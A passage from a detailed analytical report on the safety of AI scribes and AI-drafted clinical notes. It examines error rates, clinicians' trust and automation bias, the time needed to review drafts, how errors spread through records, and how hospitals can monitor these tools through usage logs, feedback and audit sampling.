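One argument is that scribes help patients indirectly by relieving their doctors' burnout. Sucharitrak cites a survey of more than 6,500 US physicians in which those with burnout had more than double the risk of reporting a recent significant medical error. The survey cannot show that burnout caused the errors, because making a serious error could also lead to burnout. Even if relieving burnout prevents some errors, scribes may introduce others.

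The single mild adverse event at UCLA is only limited reassurance. If potentially serious errors were as common as in the UC Davis audit (5.3% of drafts), about 800 of the roughly 15,000 UCLA visits with a scribe would have produced a draft containing one. It is unclear from the trial whether physicians corrected nearly all of these errors, or whether most of the remaining errors did no harm within two months or did harm that nobody connected with the note. Even if every harm had been detected and none was serious, 15,000 visits would rule out only rates of serious harm above about one in 5,000.

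Other accounts describe harm that could happen. In an interview with Medical Economics (2025), a researcher explained how a normal-looking examination in a note could hide a serious condition, or a missing symptom could delay a diagnosis. The Duke participants' five safety concerns are also about faults in notes, not injuries to patients. Dr. Jayne writes that most of her physician colleagues expect a significant legal judgment eventually against someone who failed to read a note properly, whether a person or software wrote it. Evidence from such claims would be slow to appear, since a malpractice case can take years and a settlement may stay private.

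Suppose the man who stopped his blood thinner has a stroke four months after his doctor signed a note that doesn't mention he stopped, and he goes to a different hospital. The doctors there see a blood thinner on his list and conclude that he had a stroke despite taking it, which does happen. To find the real cause, someone would have to ask him or his family, doubt the note, and look for the recording, which the clinic may have deleted the week the doctor signed the note. The signed note names the doctor as its author, so an investigator would most likely attribute the omission to her. That might be right, because she could have left it out of a note she typed herself.

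Nobody can reliably trace harm from faulty notes case by case, so researchers have to compare rates, and detecting a difference between such low rates takes very large studies. If one visit in 10,000 led to serious harm through a faulty note when doctors wrote their own, and AI scribes doubled that rate, a study would need about 235,000 visits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if it found every case. That is nearly ten times the number of visits in either of UCLA's scribe groups.

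Several health systems together could collect the number of notes needed within a year or two. UW Health alone had produced 208,447 notes with its scribe by January 2026. The systems would also need to know which notes began as AI drafts. A hospital can prepare cheaply by adding a question to its incident form about whether AI drafted the note, and by keeping the unedited draft with the signed version. An investigator could then see whether an error came from the software or from the person who edited the draft.

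## Whether clinicians trust drafts the right amount, from surveys, interviews and experiments

An error in a draft gets into the signed record only if the signing clinician misses it, so a hospital needs to know how closely its clinicians check. Most researchers have studied this by asking clinicians what they think of the tool. Only a few have given clinicians text with known mistakes and recorded what they did.

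### What clinicians say

In interviews, doctors mostly describe a sensible, moderate trust in AI drafts. Most physicians in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, a study at one site, took a "trust but verify" approach. They found that the scribe captured visits thoroughly and saw catching its mistakes as their own job. Some admitted that they probably trusted it too much. One assumed it was accurate even for visits in languages the physician did not speak and could not check. Others distrusted the scribe so much that checking its notes used up much of the time it saved. One physician perhaps came closest to calibrated trust, having learned the tool's limits through use and worked around them, for instance by combining the scribe with other ways of writing the note.

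In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, psychiatric clinicians who tried a scribe with simulated patients were at first anxious about whether it was catching everything. One saw a draft that described a patient's mood as euphoric when it was not. Another thought such mistakes were useful, because people would come to over-rely on a scribe that had been right for ten or twenty sessions. Junior doctors were also cautious after a simulated ward round in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*. One called the level of detail impressive, and another said that doctors would have to review everything before using it, though the same doctor might review less at the end of a night shift.

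Online forums may attract franker remarks. Atiku and Olakotan (2026), in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, analysed 484 comments from 120 Reddit threads, mostly in forums for doctors, from October 2020 to February 2026. "OpenNotes" means letting patients read their visit notes. One contributor insisted on always proofreading, because doctors become responsible for any hallucination in a note they sign. Another, in a different thread, wrote that any system that rewards productivity discourages proofreading. A third reported leaving most assessment and plan sections, which contain the diagnosis and treatment, as the AI wrote them.

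The forum also included examples of errors that are easy to miss. A doctor saw a married couple, the wife after an admission for an orthopaedic problem and the husband after a gastrointestinal bleed. The scribe's note gave the wife both problems. The note was plausible, and the doctor noticed the error only from having been at the visit. A patient with an accent, who had been in hospital with severe shingles, described a note that discussed HIV and how it might have been transmitted, which nobody had corrected.

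Patients who read their notes could catch some of these mistakes. Atiku and Olakotan cite earlier research in which patients found serious errors in their notes but faced barriers to speaking up. They argue that access to notes protects patients only if patients also have a practical way to get a note corrected. Contributors also complained that AI text loses the individual voice that colleagues rely on and the warmth and clarity that patients need.

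The study cannot show how many doctors sign drafts unread, because Reddit users are anonymous, a bizarre note makes a better post than an ordinary one, and Atiku and Olakotan set out to interpret arguments rather than count opinions. But some commenters who present themselves as clinicians say they check drafts only lightly, which they may be less willing to admit in a survey run by their employer.

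### Satisfaction and calibration

Clinicians can be satisfied with an AI scribe without coming to trust AI more. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) reports on a University of Pennsylvania pilot of DAX Copilot, which surveyed 46 clinicians before they got the scribe and 37 of them after five weeks of use. The clinicians rated its usability 76.6 out of 100, and their agreement that documentation left them mentally overloaded fell from 5.72 to 2.32 on a seven-point scale. But their confidence that AI could record and interpret a conversation appropriately rose only from 4.78 to 4.86.

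That average also conceals changes in both directions, as six clinicians came to agree that AI could do the job and five came to disagree. If the five who lost confidence were the ones whose drafts contained more errors, their trust was becoming better calibrated, but not if they merely disliked the scribe's prose. The survey results don't show which happened, because the survey measured trust but not the tool's reliability.

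Satisfaction can rise because clinicians miss errors. Suppose two doctors review the same 50 drafts, five of which contain a serious error. One doctor finds all five and the other finds one. The doctor who found one will probably rate the scribe higher, even though four serious errors remain in her patients' records.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that clinicians relied on clinical AI too much in some studies and too little in others. Ten of 57 studies described over-reliance or related biases, in which clinicians sometimes accepted wrong recommendations. In others, clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing an error, although the tool was performing as well as they should have expected. The reviewers warn that clinicians' reliance on a tool can change while their stated confidence stays the same.

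Marquis, Kopp and colleagues (2026) asked about trust directly in a survey of 16 doctors with access to a scribe, reported in *AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians*. With 16 people, one changed answer moves a percentage by about six points, and the answers describe only what the doctors believe.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a useful measure by asking clinicians about particular documents. At a Dutch hospital, Epic's hospital-course tool, running on GPT-4o, wrote a second summary for each of 292 patients who already had one from a physician. Two clinicians read each pair without knowing which was which and said whether they would trust each summary for routine clinical use. Both trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%.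 Neither trusted the AI's summary in 3.1% of cases.

Both sets of summaries had a median quality score of 14 out of 15, so a board that looked only at the scores would have seen no difference. The AI summaries were more concise but less complete, and the missing content may partly explain why raters trusted them less. The raters did not know which summaries came from software, so they were not reacting to AI's reputation. But the trust question had no scoring guide, so their answers reflect a general impression. They also read unedited summaries, whereas doctors at the hospital now receive them as drafts to correct.

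### What clinicians do when the draft is wrong

The best-known experiment on whether clinicians catch errors in AI drafts used replies to patients. In 2025, in a study separate from their audit of two scribes, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians removed them before "sending" the replies. The physicians missed about two-thirds, which works out to about 53 of 80 chances to correct a flawed draft. Medical Economics described the errors as serious.

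These doctors were handling simulated messages, so they may have been less careful than with their own patients. But 22% of the drafts were flawed, which gave them more reason to be suspicious than usual. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) argues that a tool that is nearly always right tempts people to stop checking. Its example is the UC Davis pilot, in which doctors signed nearly 15% of notes without editing them. Those notes may have needed no edits, so the figure alone does not show carelessness.

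*Augmentation or erosion*, a narrative review, describes a stricter test of automation bias in radiology. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The suggestions were correct for the first ten, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

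Experience helped the mammogram readers but did not fully protect them. The run of correct suggestions resembles a clinician's first weeks with a good scribe, which supports the psychiatric clinician's worry about a tool that rarely fails. But a mammogram rating is a single judgement of an image, while a note contains dozens of statements, many of which the doctor can check against her own memory. The review also found no study that directly tested whether fluent AI text makes automation bias worse.

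In a study by Small and colleagues at NYU Langone, ten residents had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve a hospital course, without knowing whether a physician or Epic's tool had written it. They changed an average of 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Hospitalists then compared the edited versions. They found fewer confabulations in the version that began as physician text in 26% of 200 comparisons, and fewer in the version that began as AI text in 9.5%. The rest were ties, and most of the differences were slight.

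The researchers call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead doctors short of time to make more documentation errors than they do now. The residents did not know the source of the drafts, so they could not have been deferring to AI, but they may have thought well-organised prose needed less checking. The AI drafts may also have contained more errors before editing. The researchers planted no errors and compared confabulations only after editing, so nobody can work out what share of the errors the residents missed. The edited AI versions were more complete, which also matters to the next doctor.

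*From authoring to editing*, which proposes a set of skills for trainees who use ambient scribes, points out that human review of visit notes protects patients only if clinicians actually do the review and do it well. It argues that published evidence has not established that they do either.

Physicians at UC Davis found a potentially serious error in 5.3% of drafts, but this figure can't be multiplied by a miss rate from another study to estimate how many signed notes contain such an error. It counts only the errors that the signing physicians noticed while filling in an evaluation form. Multiplying it by a miss rate of two-thirds would therefore give an invalid estimate of about 35 in every 1,000 signed notes.

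### How far replies to patients stand in for notes

Drafted replies and drafted notes both appear in the EHR as fluent text that a busy clinician must approve. Approving either one takes far less effort than checking it.

However, clinicians know more about the events described in some drafts than in others. A doctor who signs a visit note has just seen the patient and can recall whether she listened to the patient's lungs. A physician answering a message may have to check the chart to learn whether the patient takes a particular drug, and the physicians in the experiment had never met the patients, who were invented. Their position was closer to that of a hospitalist signing the summary of a stay that colleagues managed. The two-thirds figure is therefore more worrying for hospital-course summaries than for visit notes. For visit notes, it probably overstates how often a doctor would miss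 an invented event, although she may forget a detail that the scribe left out.

Clinicians also use drafted replies to patients less than drafted notes. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the activity logs of 75 health professionals in New York City and found that they used 19.4% of drafted replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports low use in other pilots too, with nearly all drafts needing edits. A clinician can ignore a poor reply and write two sentences of her own, but one who uses a scribe to avoid writing notes is less likely to start a note over. Practitioners in UW Health's trial used the scribe for most of their notes.

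Length also matters. A reply may be one paragraph, while a visit note may have a history, an examination, a medication list and several plans, and a mistake could be in any of them. Researchers could settle the comparison by planting errors in visit notes and having clinicians review notes of their own visits the same day. With the clinicians' agreement, a hospital could do this in a copy of the record that no one uses for care.

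### What a reader cannot see in the draft

An omission is harder to spot than a false statement, which is at least on the page. When the doctor of the man with the cough reads "lungs clear on examination", she can ask herself whether that is true. Nothing in the note prompts her to ask about the blood thinner he stopped, so unless she remembers it, she has to work out what the note should contain and compare that with the draft. *For the record* similarly attributes the difficulty to having to recognise something absent instead of correcting something present.

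Doctors who use chart summaries report omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 written comments on summaries in the EHR. Most comments were positive, but those describing inaccuracies mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. The comments include only omissions the physicians noticed, perhaps because they knew the patient or went on to read the chart. A physician who relied on the summary alone would have found fewer.

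AI drafts can easily leave out the reasoning behind a treatment. Atiku and colleagues' paper on oversight asymmetry describes a Reddit post by an inpatient rehabilitation clinician who had received an AI-written discharge summary. The summary listed the patient's new medicines correctly but did not explain an unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anticonvulsant. The clinician could not tell whether the patient had ever had a seizure or whether anyone planned to reduce the dose. Every statement in the summary could be true, so a reviewer looking for false statements would have approved it.

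Atiku and colleagues use the discharge of newborns from intensive care to ask what a reviewer would need in order to check such a document. A baby is ready to go home when its condition is stable and its parents can look after it, which staff learn over days of observation and teaching. One parent described a doctor who wanted to remove a feeding tube and nurses who successfully argued for waiting one more day. If nobody wrote down the nurses' reasons, a summary drafted from the chart could not include them, and the doctor who signed it could learn them only by asking the nurses.

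With only the draft, she could notice an implausible dose, a contradiction between two paragraphs or a missing follow-up appointment, but she could not tell whether the feeding history was right, whether the parents had learned to prepare the milk, or whether keeping the tube in had been a close decision.

That list is an inference that no one has tested, so the study is best read as a list of things to test. Atiku and colleagues observed no AI-drafted newborn discharge and did not measure what reviewers detect. They first looked for discussions of AI in newborn discharge documents, found almost none, and widened the question before they began coding. Their discharge accounts come from people describing ordinary care, and their point about missing reasons rests mainly on the rehabilitation clinician's thread.

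The threads suggest that clinicians need authority as well as the time and information usually listed. In one, nurses refused to sign paperwork for a discharge they considered unsafe, and their manager completed it. In another, a nurse practitioner could not discharge anyone without a senior doctor's review, so she always had someone to raise a concern with. A clinician who finds the same omission in ten summaries can correct each one but may have no way to get the setting that causes it changed. A board could let clinicians report repeated faults from within the EHR and require someone to answer.

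### Two minutes saved and one minute forty to read

Checking a draft takes time, and the time saved is small. GAO cites a study in which AI scribes cut documentation time by 20%, or two minutes per appointment. It does not name the study, but the figures match those of Duggan and colleagues, who found that clinicians' time in notes fell from 10.3 to 8.2 minutes per appointment.

For example, a doctor who reads 240 words a minute would need about 1.67 minutes to read a 400-word note once, leaving 20 seconds of the two minutes saved. When Duggan and colleagues adjusted for differences such as specialty and workload, the saving fell to 1.6 minutes, slightly less than one reading.

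Scribes may still save time, because the 8.2 minutes already include whatever reading and editing the Pennsylvania clinicians did, and are long enough for a full reading. A doctor who reads every draft properly still saves the two minutes, but one who signs without reading would lose most of the time she saves if she checked each draft properly. The average does not show how many doctors of each kind were in the pilot, which matters because those who sign without reading save more time.

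The calculation also assumes that checking a draft only means reading it, but comparing a dose with the medication list takes longer, and so does correcting it. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. Drafts can also make notes longer, and at Pennsylvania the total length of clinicians' notes rose by about a fifth. On the other hand, the calculation ignores the mental effort that doctors say a scribe saves them, and doctors who type their own notes need to reread them too.

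Over a day of 20 visits, the scribe saves 40 minutes, and reading every note once takes 33. If managers use the saving to add two patients to the clinic, doctors lose that reading time. Some doctors in the discussions that Atiku and colleagues collected predicted this, though none said it had happened. Before launch, a board could ask the hospital to commit to not raising visit targets because of the scribe until it has measured how long proper checking takes.

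The NYU Langone residents had even less time. An average AI-drafted hospital course was 282 words long, which takes about 70 seconds to read at the same speed. That left about 1 minute 50 seconds of their three minutes to decide what was wrong and fix it.

### After the signature

Once a clinician signs a note, later readers and software treat it as a source. Suppose the doctor signs the draft that still lists the man's blood thinner as a current medicine, and a colleague copies the list into her own note the following month. Before a surgical appointment, a chart-summary feature finds the drug in both notes and includes it in its summary. To the surgeon, this looks like independent confirmation, although both entries come from one mistake. If the man later has a stroke, emergency doctors may hesitate to give him clot-dissolving treatment, which is more dangerous for people on blood thinners.

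Correcting the original note would not correct the copy or the digest. In one of the Reddit threads, a contributor described a therapist who found out late that her scribe had been attributing statements to the wrong speaker in many of her charts. By then, anyone who had used those charts might have passed the errors on.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) added synthetic AI content, including diagnoses that the records did not support, to MIMIC-III, a collection of real hospital records that predates AI-written notes. When language models summarised the altered records, unsupported diagnoses appeared in the summaries even when the added text had worded them cautiously. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the problem. A clinician on the team, who had not seen the automated evaluator's verdicts, agreed with it on 22 of 24 pairs of summaries about whether a planted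 diagnosis had carried over.

The experiment covers one step, from an altered record to a summary. It does not measure how often real scribes add unsupported diagnoses, or how errors build up over years as each signed summary feeds the next. The researchers call for simulations over several rounds. The experiment also left out the clinician, who might strike out a doubtful diagnosis or record a possibility as established fact by signing the summary. Omissions would be even harder to trace, because a stopped medicine that never entered the record leaves no entry to follow.

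### Whether a signature is enough

The case for sign-off as an adequate safeguard is reasonable. The doctor knows the patient, has a professional duty to get the record right, and can change any word. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. According to RT Magazine, the researchers who found AI notes inferior to human ones for the Veterans Health Administration advised using AI scribes only for drafts that a clinician reviews and edits. One contributor in Atiku and colleagues' threads always read the AI summary, checked the details and added what was missing, and still estimated that it had at least halved the time needed.

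Critics reply that the signature puts the blame on clinicians without giving them the means to check the draft. Atiku and Olakotan call it a "legal shock absorber" for the institution. The hospital chooses the tool, its settings and the length of the clinic, while the doctor is responsible for the text. The contributor who blamed productivity targets made the same complaint from the inside. On this view, if a hospital knows that the schedule makes it impossible for clinicians to read every draft, a policy requiring them to do so mainly protects the hospital.

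The speech-recognition figures do not settle the question, because a misheard word is usually easier to spot than a fluent error such as combining the couple's histories. If hospitals could only trust signatures or ban drafts, the supporters would have the better argument, since unassisted doctors also forget things. But a hospital can treat sign-off as a control that works only when the signer knows the case and has time to read, and it can test how well sign-off works for each kind of draft.

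Professional accountability still has a place in such a system, because doctors would have even less reason to read the note if nobody were responsible for it. The hospital can hold a doctor to account for ignoring a contradiction on the page, but it makes less sense to discipline her for missing a fact that was in neither the draft nor any source she had time to open.

### Source links and other remedies

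The most developed remedy is to link each statement in a draft to the chart entry behind it. After the residents' experiment, NYU Langone and Epic added such links to the hospital-course tool. A doctor who doubts that a patient received an antibiotic can open the note that mentions it instead of searching two weeks of entries. In *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review), William Small, who led the study, said users also need to know that the software can be convincing when it is wrong.

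Users seem to value the links. In a thread on an EHR summary feature, several participants said the links were what made it useful. An anaesthetist who often had only minutes to learn the history of a child with complex needs used the summary as a starting point for reading the chart. These are impressions, and NYU Langone had not yet tested the links when Small described them. It planned a trial that would turn the tool on for some clinicians and not others, and compare the quality of their notes and the time they took. The trial would measure the effect of the whole tool, but not the separate effect of the links or how many errors doctors catch.

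Results from other kinds of AI are a reason for caution. The scoping review on human–AI collaboration found two studies in which adding explanations or integrating the AI better into clinicians' work did not change how much they relied on it. A link to the source note may also reassure a doctor who never clicks it. If she does click, and last month's note wrongly lists the blood thinner, she will conclude that the draft is correct.

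Links also start from what the draft says, so they do little to reveal omissions. A hospital could ask its vendor for a list of important chart entries that the draft does not mention, such as medicines stopped during the stay. A doctor could read five such items in seconds and would not have to remember them. Making a similar list for an ambient scribe's draft would require the transcript, which the hospital might already have deleted.

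Training is the other common proposal. *From authoring to editing* treats reviewing drafts as a skill trainees have to learn, which makes sense for young doctors who may never have written many notes unaided. NYU Langone also lists education and prompts within the EHR among its priorities. Neither has results on missed errors yet.

A board could test any of these remedies with planted errors. To test source links, for example, it would give two groups of clinicians the same flawed drafts, half with false statements and half with omissions, and include links for only one group. If clinicians caught a third of the errors without links and half with them, each group would need to review about 135 flawed drafts for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At four flawed drafts per clinician, that is 34 clinicians in each group, and somewhat more because results from the same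 clinician tend to be similar. The board should also include plenty of correct drafts, so that clinicians don't learn to expect a mistake. It should record how long each clinician takes, because a remedy that helps clinicians catch more errors but doubles their reading time may be impractical in a full clinic.

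## What boards learn after a feature goes live, from usage logs and monitoring

A planted-error test takes clinicians away from their work, so a hospital can run one only occasionally. The EHR and the scribe vendor's software collect data on every draft. They can log who used the feature, how long a note stayed open, how much of the draft survived and when the clinician signed. A board can get these figures with almost no effort, but none of them measures whether the note is correct.

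| Logged figure | Reassuring reading | Worrying reading | What would help tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits with a drafted note | Clinicians find the drafts useful | Signing a draft is the quickest way to finish | Reading notes from the heaviest users |
| Time in notes | Less typing | Less checking | Comparing the time with the length of the note |
| Share of draft text kept | Good drafts | Unread drafts | Checking unedited notes against the recording or chart |
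| Time from draft to signature | Clinicians sign while they remember the visit | Clinicians sign without reading | Logging when the clinician first opened the draft |

### Use, edits and time

*A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, which lists Abridge among its authors' affiliations, reports that UW Health followed 20 clinicians before its trial and found they used Abridge's scribe for a median of 65.4% of eligible notes. The team set a minimum of 48% to guide who got a licence. The minimum is a sensible way to manage spending, but it gives clinicians close to it a reason to use the scribe in visits it handles badly. Low use can also reflect good judgement. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, 11 of 23 trainees used the scribe, compared with nine of 40 consultants.

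The edit rate can be hard to interpret. In the UC Davis pilot, the vendor calculated it by dividing the number of words a physician added, replaced or deleted by the length of the final note. Taylor and colleagues report a median edit rate of 9.0%, with individual physicians' averages ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply the rate for only 960 of the 7,545 notes, so a hospital that relies on a vendor for this measure should check how many notes it covers.

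Counting changed words gives every word equal weight. If the draft for the man with the cough states that he "continues" his blood thinner and the doctor changes that to "stopped", she has changed one word in a 400-word note, or 0.25%. Rearranging his history to suit her taste might count as a 30% change. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* makes the same criticism of similarity scores for whole notes, which don't show what changed.

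A board learns a little more by counting each kind of change. In the emergency department study, clinicians added a median of 50 words to each draft and deleted none, so they were mostly filling in what was missing. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared drafts from two vendors with the final text of 62,811 note sections. Clinicians deleted 216,199 sentences and added 165,939, roughly three of each per section. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found a group of heavy editors, 13.5% of the total, who seemed to restructure their drafts wholesale. A few such editors can raise a hospital's average edit rate even if everyone else signs drafts almost unchanged.

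Researchers are working on better measures. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) splits each edited passage into "atomic" edits, each with a single purpose, and describes what the clinician was trying to do. These descriptions separated changes of meaning from changes of style better than the raw text did. A board could use a simpler version, counting only edits to medicines, allergies, diagnoses and negatives. That count would measure the errors clinicians caught but still omit the ones they missed, which was the concern at NYU Langone.

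Signing times can mislead boards, because clinicians can sign notes earlier without spending less time on them. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, emergency clinicians using AI finished notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients who stayed in the hospital and 6.0 hours earlier for those who went home. They finished earlier because they started sooner. The 164 clinicians who wrote notes both ways spent about as long actively editing each kind, a median of 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 without.

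If a doctor signs a 400-word note 15 seconds after first opening it, the timestamps show that the doctor hasn't read it all. A board could track the share of notes signed this quickly. It probably shouldn't use that figure to discipline individual doctors, because they would quickly learn to leave a note open while they did something else.

### Ratings at a Belgian hospital

Clinicians can also report directly that a draft is wrong. Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, put a language model assistant with a built-in rating tool inside Epic. The assistant drafts parts of notes and answers clinicians' questions about the patient whose chart is open, using the chart, outside records and medical literature.

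*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, by the hospital's own team, reports that the ethics committee classed the project as a practice study, which allowed it to go live without a clinical trial protocol. The medical directors authorised it collectively, and the team completed a data protection assessment. The hospital also notified the Belgian medicines agency that the assistant was a medical device for in-house use. The model runs on the hospital's own server, so no supplier can change it without notice.

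In the one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians from nine specialties held 482 conversations with the assistant. Eighteen used it daily and five stopped using it. They rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%), 25 positively and 22 negatively. The most common reason they gave for a negative rating was an omission, and these complaints revealed that the assistant could not see some pathology results because the hospital's system had not indexed them correctly. The only reported hallucination was a statement that doctors were considering palliative care, which was true but not written in the chart. Nobody rated any drafted notes, although note writing made up 15% of the conversations.

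The hospital then opened the assistant to physicians, nurses and students. From 8 May to 13 October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations, a fifth of them for writing notes, and over half the users came back at least weekly. Users left only 190 ratings, covering fewer than 1% of the answers. The team thinks the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen and knew they were being watched. It doubts that a hospital can supervise such a system through ratings alone, and suggests sampling conversations at random and using a second model to look for unsafe answers.

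Feedback was just as scarce at the University of California, San Francisco, where doctors could comment on each Abridge note from within the app. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, counted comments on 467 of 50,123 visits, or 0.93%. Of the 470 physicians, 415 never commented, and one wrote 151 comments. If serious errors were as common there as at UC Davis (5.3% of drafts), about 2,650 drafts would have contained one. Even if every comment had been about a serious error, more than four-fifths of those drafts would have received no comment.

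The comments were still useful. The largest group, 72 comments, described wrong drug names, doses or instructions. But the next largest concerned sleep medicine and seems to reflect one specialist who wrote many comments. A board can learn from comments that a kind of error exists, but not how common it is or which clinic has the worst drafts. Dai and colleagues add that a doctor may correct an error without reporting it, so a lack of comments is not evidence of safety.

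### A vendor's monitoring of its own agent

The fullest published account of monitoring a scribe is the April 2026 paper on Hyperscribe by Shah and colleagues. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the paper. Four of the nine authors, including the first, are Canvas employees or contractors, and the other five evaluated drafts for the project.

Hyperscribe is an agent that turns the conversation into separate chart actions, such as adding a diagnosis or preparing a prescription. It works in four stages and can log each one, so an engineer can find the stage where a mistake began. Before releasing a new version, Canvas runs it on 823 stored cases, 736 of them from real visits, and an AI judge grades the notes against criteria that clinicians wrote. Each round costs about $3,600 in computing. The clinicians' work took 919 hours.

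After release, Canvas relied on comments from users, who sent 107 between September and December 2025. Forty-two concerned failures to produce the right chart action, such as a one-sentence treatment plan. Eight concerned speech attributed to the wrong speaker. The team traced those eight to vague instructions at one stage, rewrote the instructions and changed the speech-recognition supplier, and then received only two more such comments. The paper also lists "cross-patient data contamination (root cause unclear)" as an example of an unsolved problem. It gives no further details, such as how many patients this affected or whether Canvas stopped the feature while it investigated.

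Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, which Shah and colleagues take as evidence that their monitoring works. The repairs probably helped, but the figures are shares of comments, with no count of visits, and could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. The users were early adopters, who may have given more feedback than most users would. The paper also gives two dates for the release behind some of the improvement, November 2024 and November 2025, and only the later one fits the period of the comments.

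### Defects at Duke

Scout is a search and summary tool inside the Duke health system's Epic record. Yeh, Gao and colleagues, who work at the institute that built Scout, analysed logs of 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users (*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, 2026). In about one task in seven, the user asked for a clinical document or note.

The logs recorded who used Scout and what it cost, but the two defects the team describes were found through clinician review and testing. In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a discharge-summary task noticed that the model sometimes misread doses written in prose and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, so only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the problem. The team told the model to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose, first in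 that task and later for every user. No faulty output had reached a chart. In May, testing exposed a rare failure in which Scout could in principle answer without supporting evidence. The team now runs two automatic checks for it before each release.

Scout's users have written 46,485 different instructions. Each is in effect a slightly different tool, and no committee could review them all. Duke asks for more evidence as an instruction spreads. A single user may run one if they check each result, but for about six to 20 users, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs. Of 752 saved instructions, two are approved for the whole health system. Even if 30 runs produced no serious errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. Duke's logs may be a stronger safeguard. They record the answer and sources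 for every run of a saved instruction, so Duke can find the people affected when a defect emerges.

### Jefferson and Geisinger

Most hospitals buy their drafting tools, so they see less of how the tools work than hospitals that build their own. Gamble's *Less “Magic,” More Augmentation* reports on a webinar, sponsored by Abridge, in which the chief medical information officers of Jefferson Health and Geisinger, both in Pennsylvania, described how they oversee such tools.

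One of Jefferson's ten AI subcommittees tracks performance measures. James McCabe's team follows its ambient scribes through Signal, Epic's data on how clinicians use the record. It tracks time in notes, work after hours and patient survey scores, and links the survey scores to individual visits. None of these measures would show that a note contained a wrong dose. McCabe reported "a significant jump in patient experience" but gave no figures. Doctors usually choose which visits to record, so the recorded visits may have differed from the others even without the scribe.

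Geisinger sorts requests by risk. A little over half are low risk and get a light review, while the riskier ones need a monitoring plan. Gamble does not report where drafted notes fall. Benjamin Hohmuth complained that the tools for monitoring are "lagging behind the tools we have in use", which he thought acceptable for now but not for long. He wants software to do the auditing, with more help from vendors. (Inova and Mount Sinai are trying a shared platform for this, as TechTarget reports.)

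Both men and a colleague from Northwell Health in New York rated Epic fairly well for its transparency and built-in dashboards. That is compatible with Hohmuth's complaint if the dashboards are better at counting minutes than errors. Geisinger has also told doctors that having the scribe does not oblige them to see more patients. This gives them less reason to hurry through a draft, which should make Geisinger's figures easier to trust.

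### One serious error in 200 notes

To find errors that clinicians missed, someone has to read signed notes. Suppose clinicians at a hospital sign 10,000 AI-drafted notes a month, and one in 200, or 50 notes, has a serious error. If reviewers read 50 notes chosen at random, they have only about a 22% chance (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) of reading at least one with a serious error.

| Notes read in a month | Chance of at least one serious error if the rate is 1 in 200 | If the rate is 1 in 100 |
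|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 39% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 300 | 78% | 95% |
| 600 | 95% | 99.8% |

A monthly sample of 50 notes with no errors is weak evidence that the error rate hasn't risen. If the rate doubled, the sample would still come back clean about 60% of the time. Reading 600 notes would nearly always turn up an error, but at 18 minutes each it would take 180 hours a month. The hospital could instead combine its monthly samples over a year, which also gives 600 notes, as long as the tool doesn't change during that time.

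A board is more likely to find serious errors if it chooses which notes to read than if it samples at random. Suppose one note in 200 has a serious error, and the fifth of notes that record a change of medicine contain four-fifths of those errors. The error rate among them is then one in 50, and a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one. The board could also choose notes that a doctor signed too quickly to have read, notes from visits with an interpreter, and hospital-course summaries by a doctor who had just met the patient. It should still read some random notes, because a targeted sample can't estimate the overall error rate and will miss problems nobody thought of.

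*Beyond Time Saved* suggests spreading the work of checking drafts among clinicians. For one visit in 20, each would write or dictate a brief note before looking at the draft, then compare the two. This is a good way to find omissions, because the draft has not yet shaped what the clinician remembers. A doctor with 20 visits a day would do this once a day, and 100 doctors would produce about 2,000 comparisons a month. The difficulty is getting doctors to do it, since most of the UC Davis volunteers did not finish 20 assessments.

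An AI judge could read all 10,000 notes, but at the error rates measured in testing, it would miss most omissions and wrongly flag more than 600 clean notes. Checking those false flags alone would take longer than reading 600 notes at random. A judge is more useful for tracking whether scores change from month to month.

### Drift

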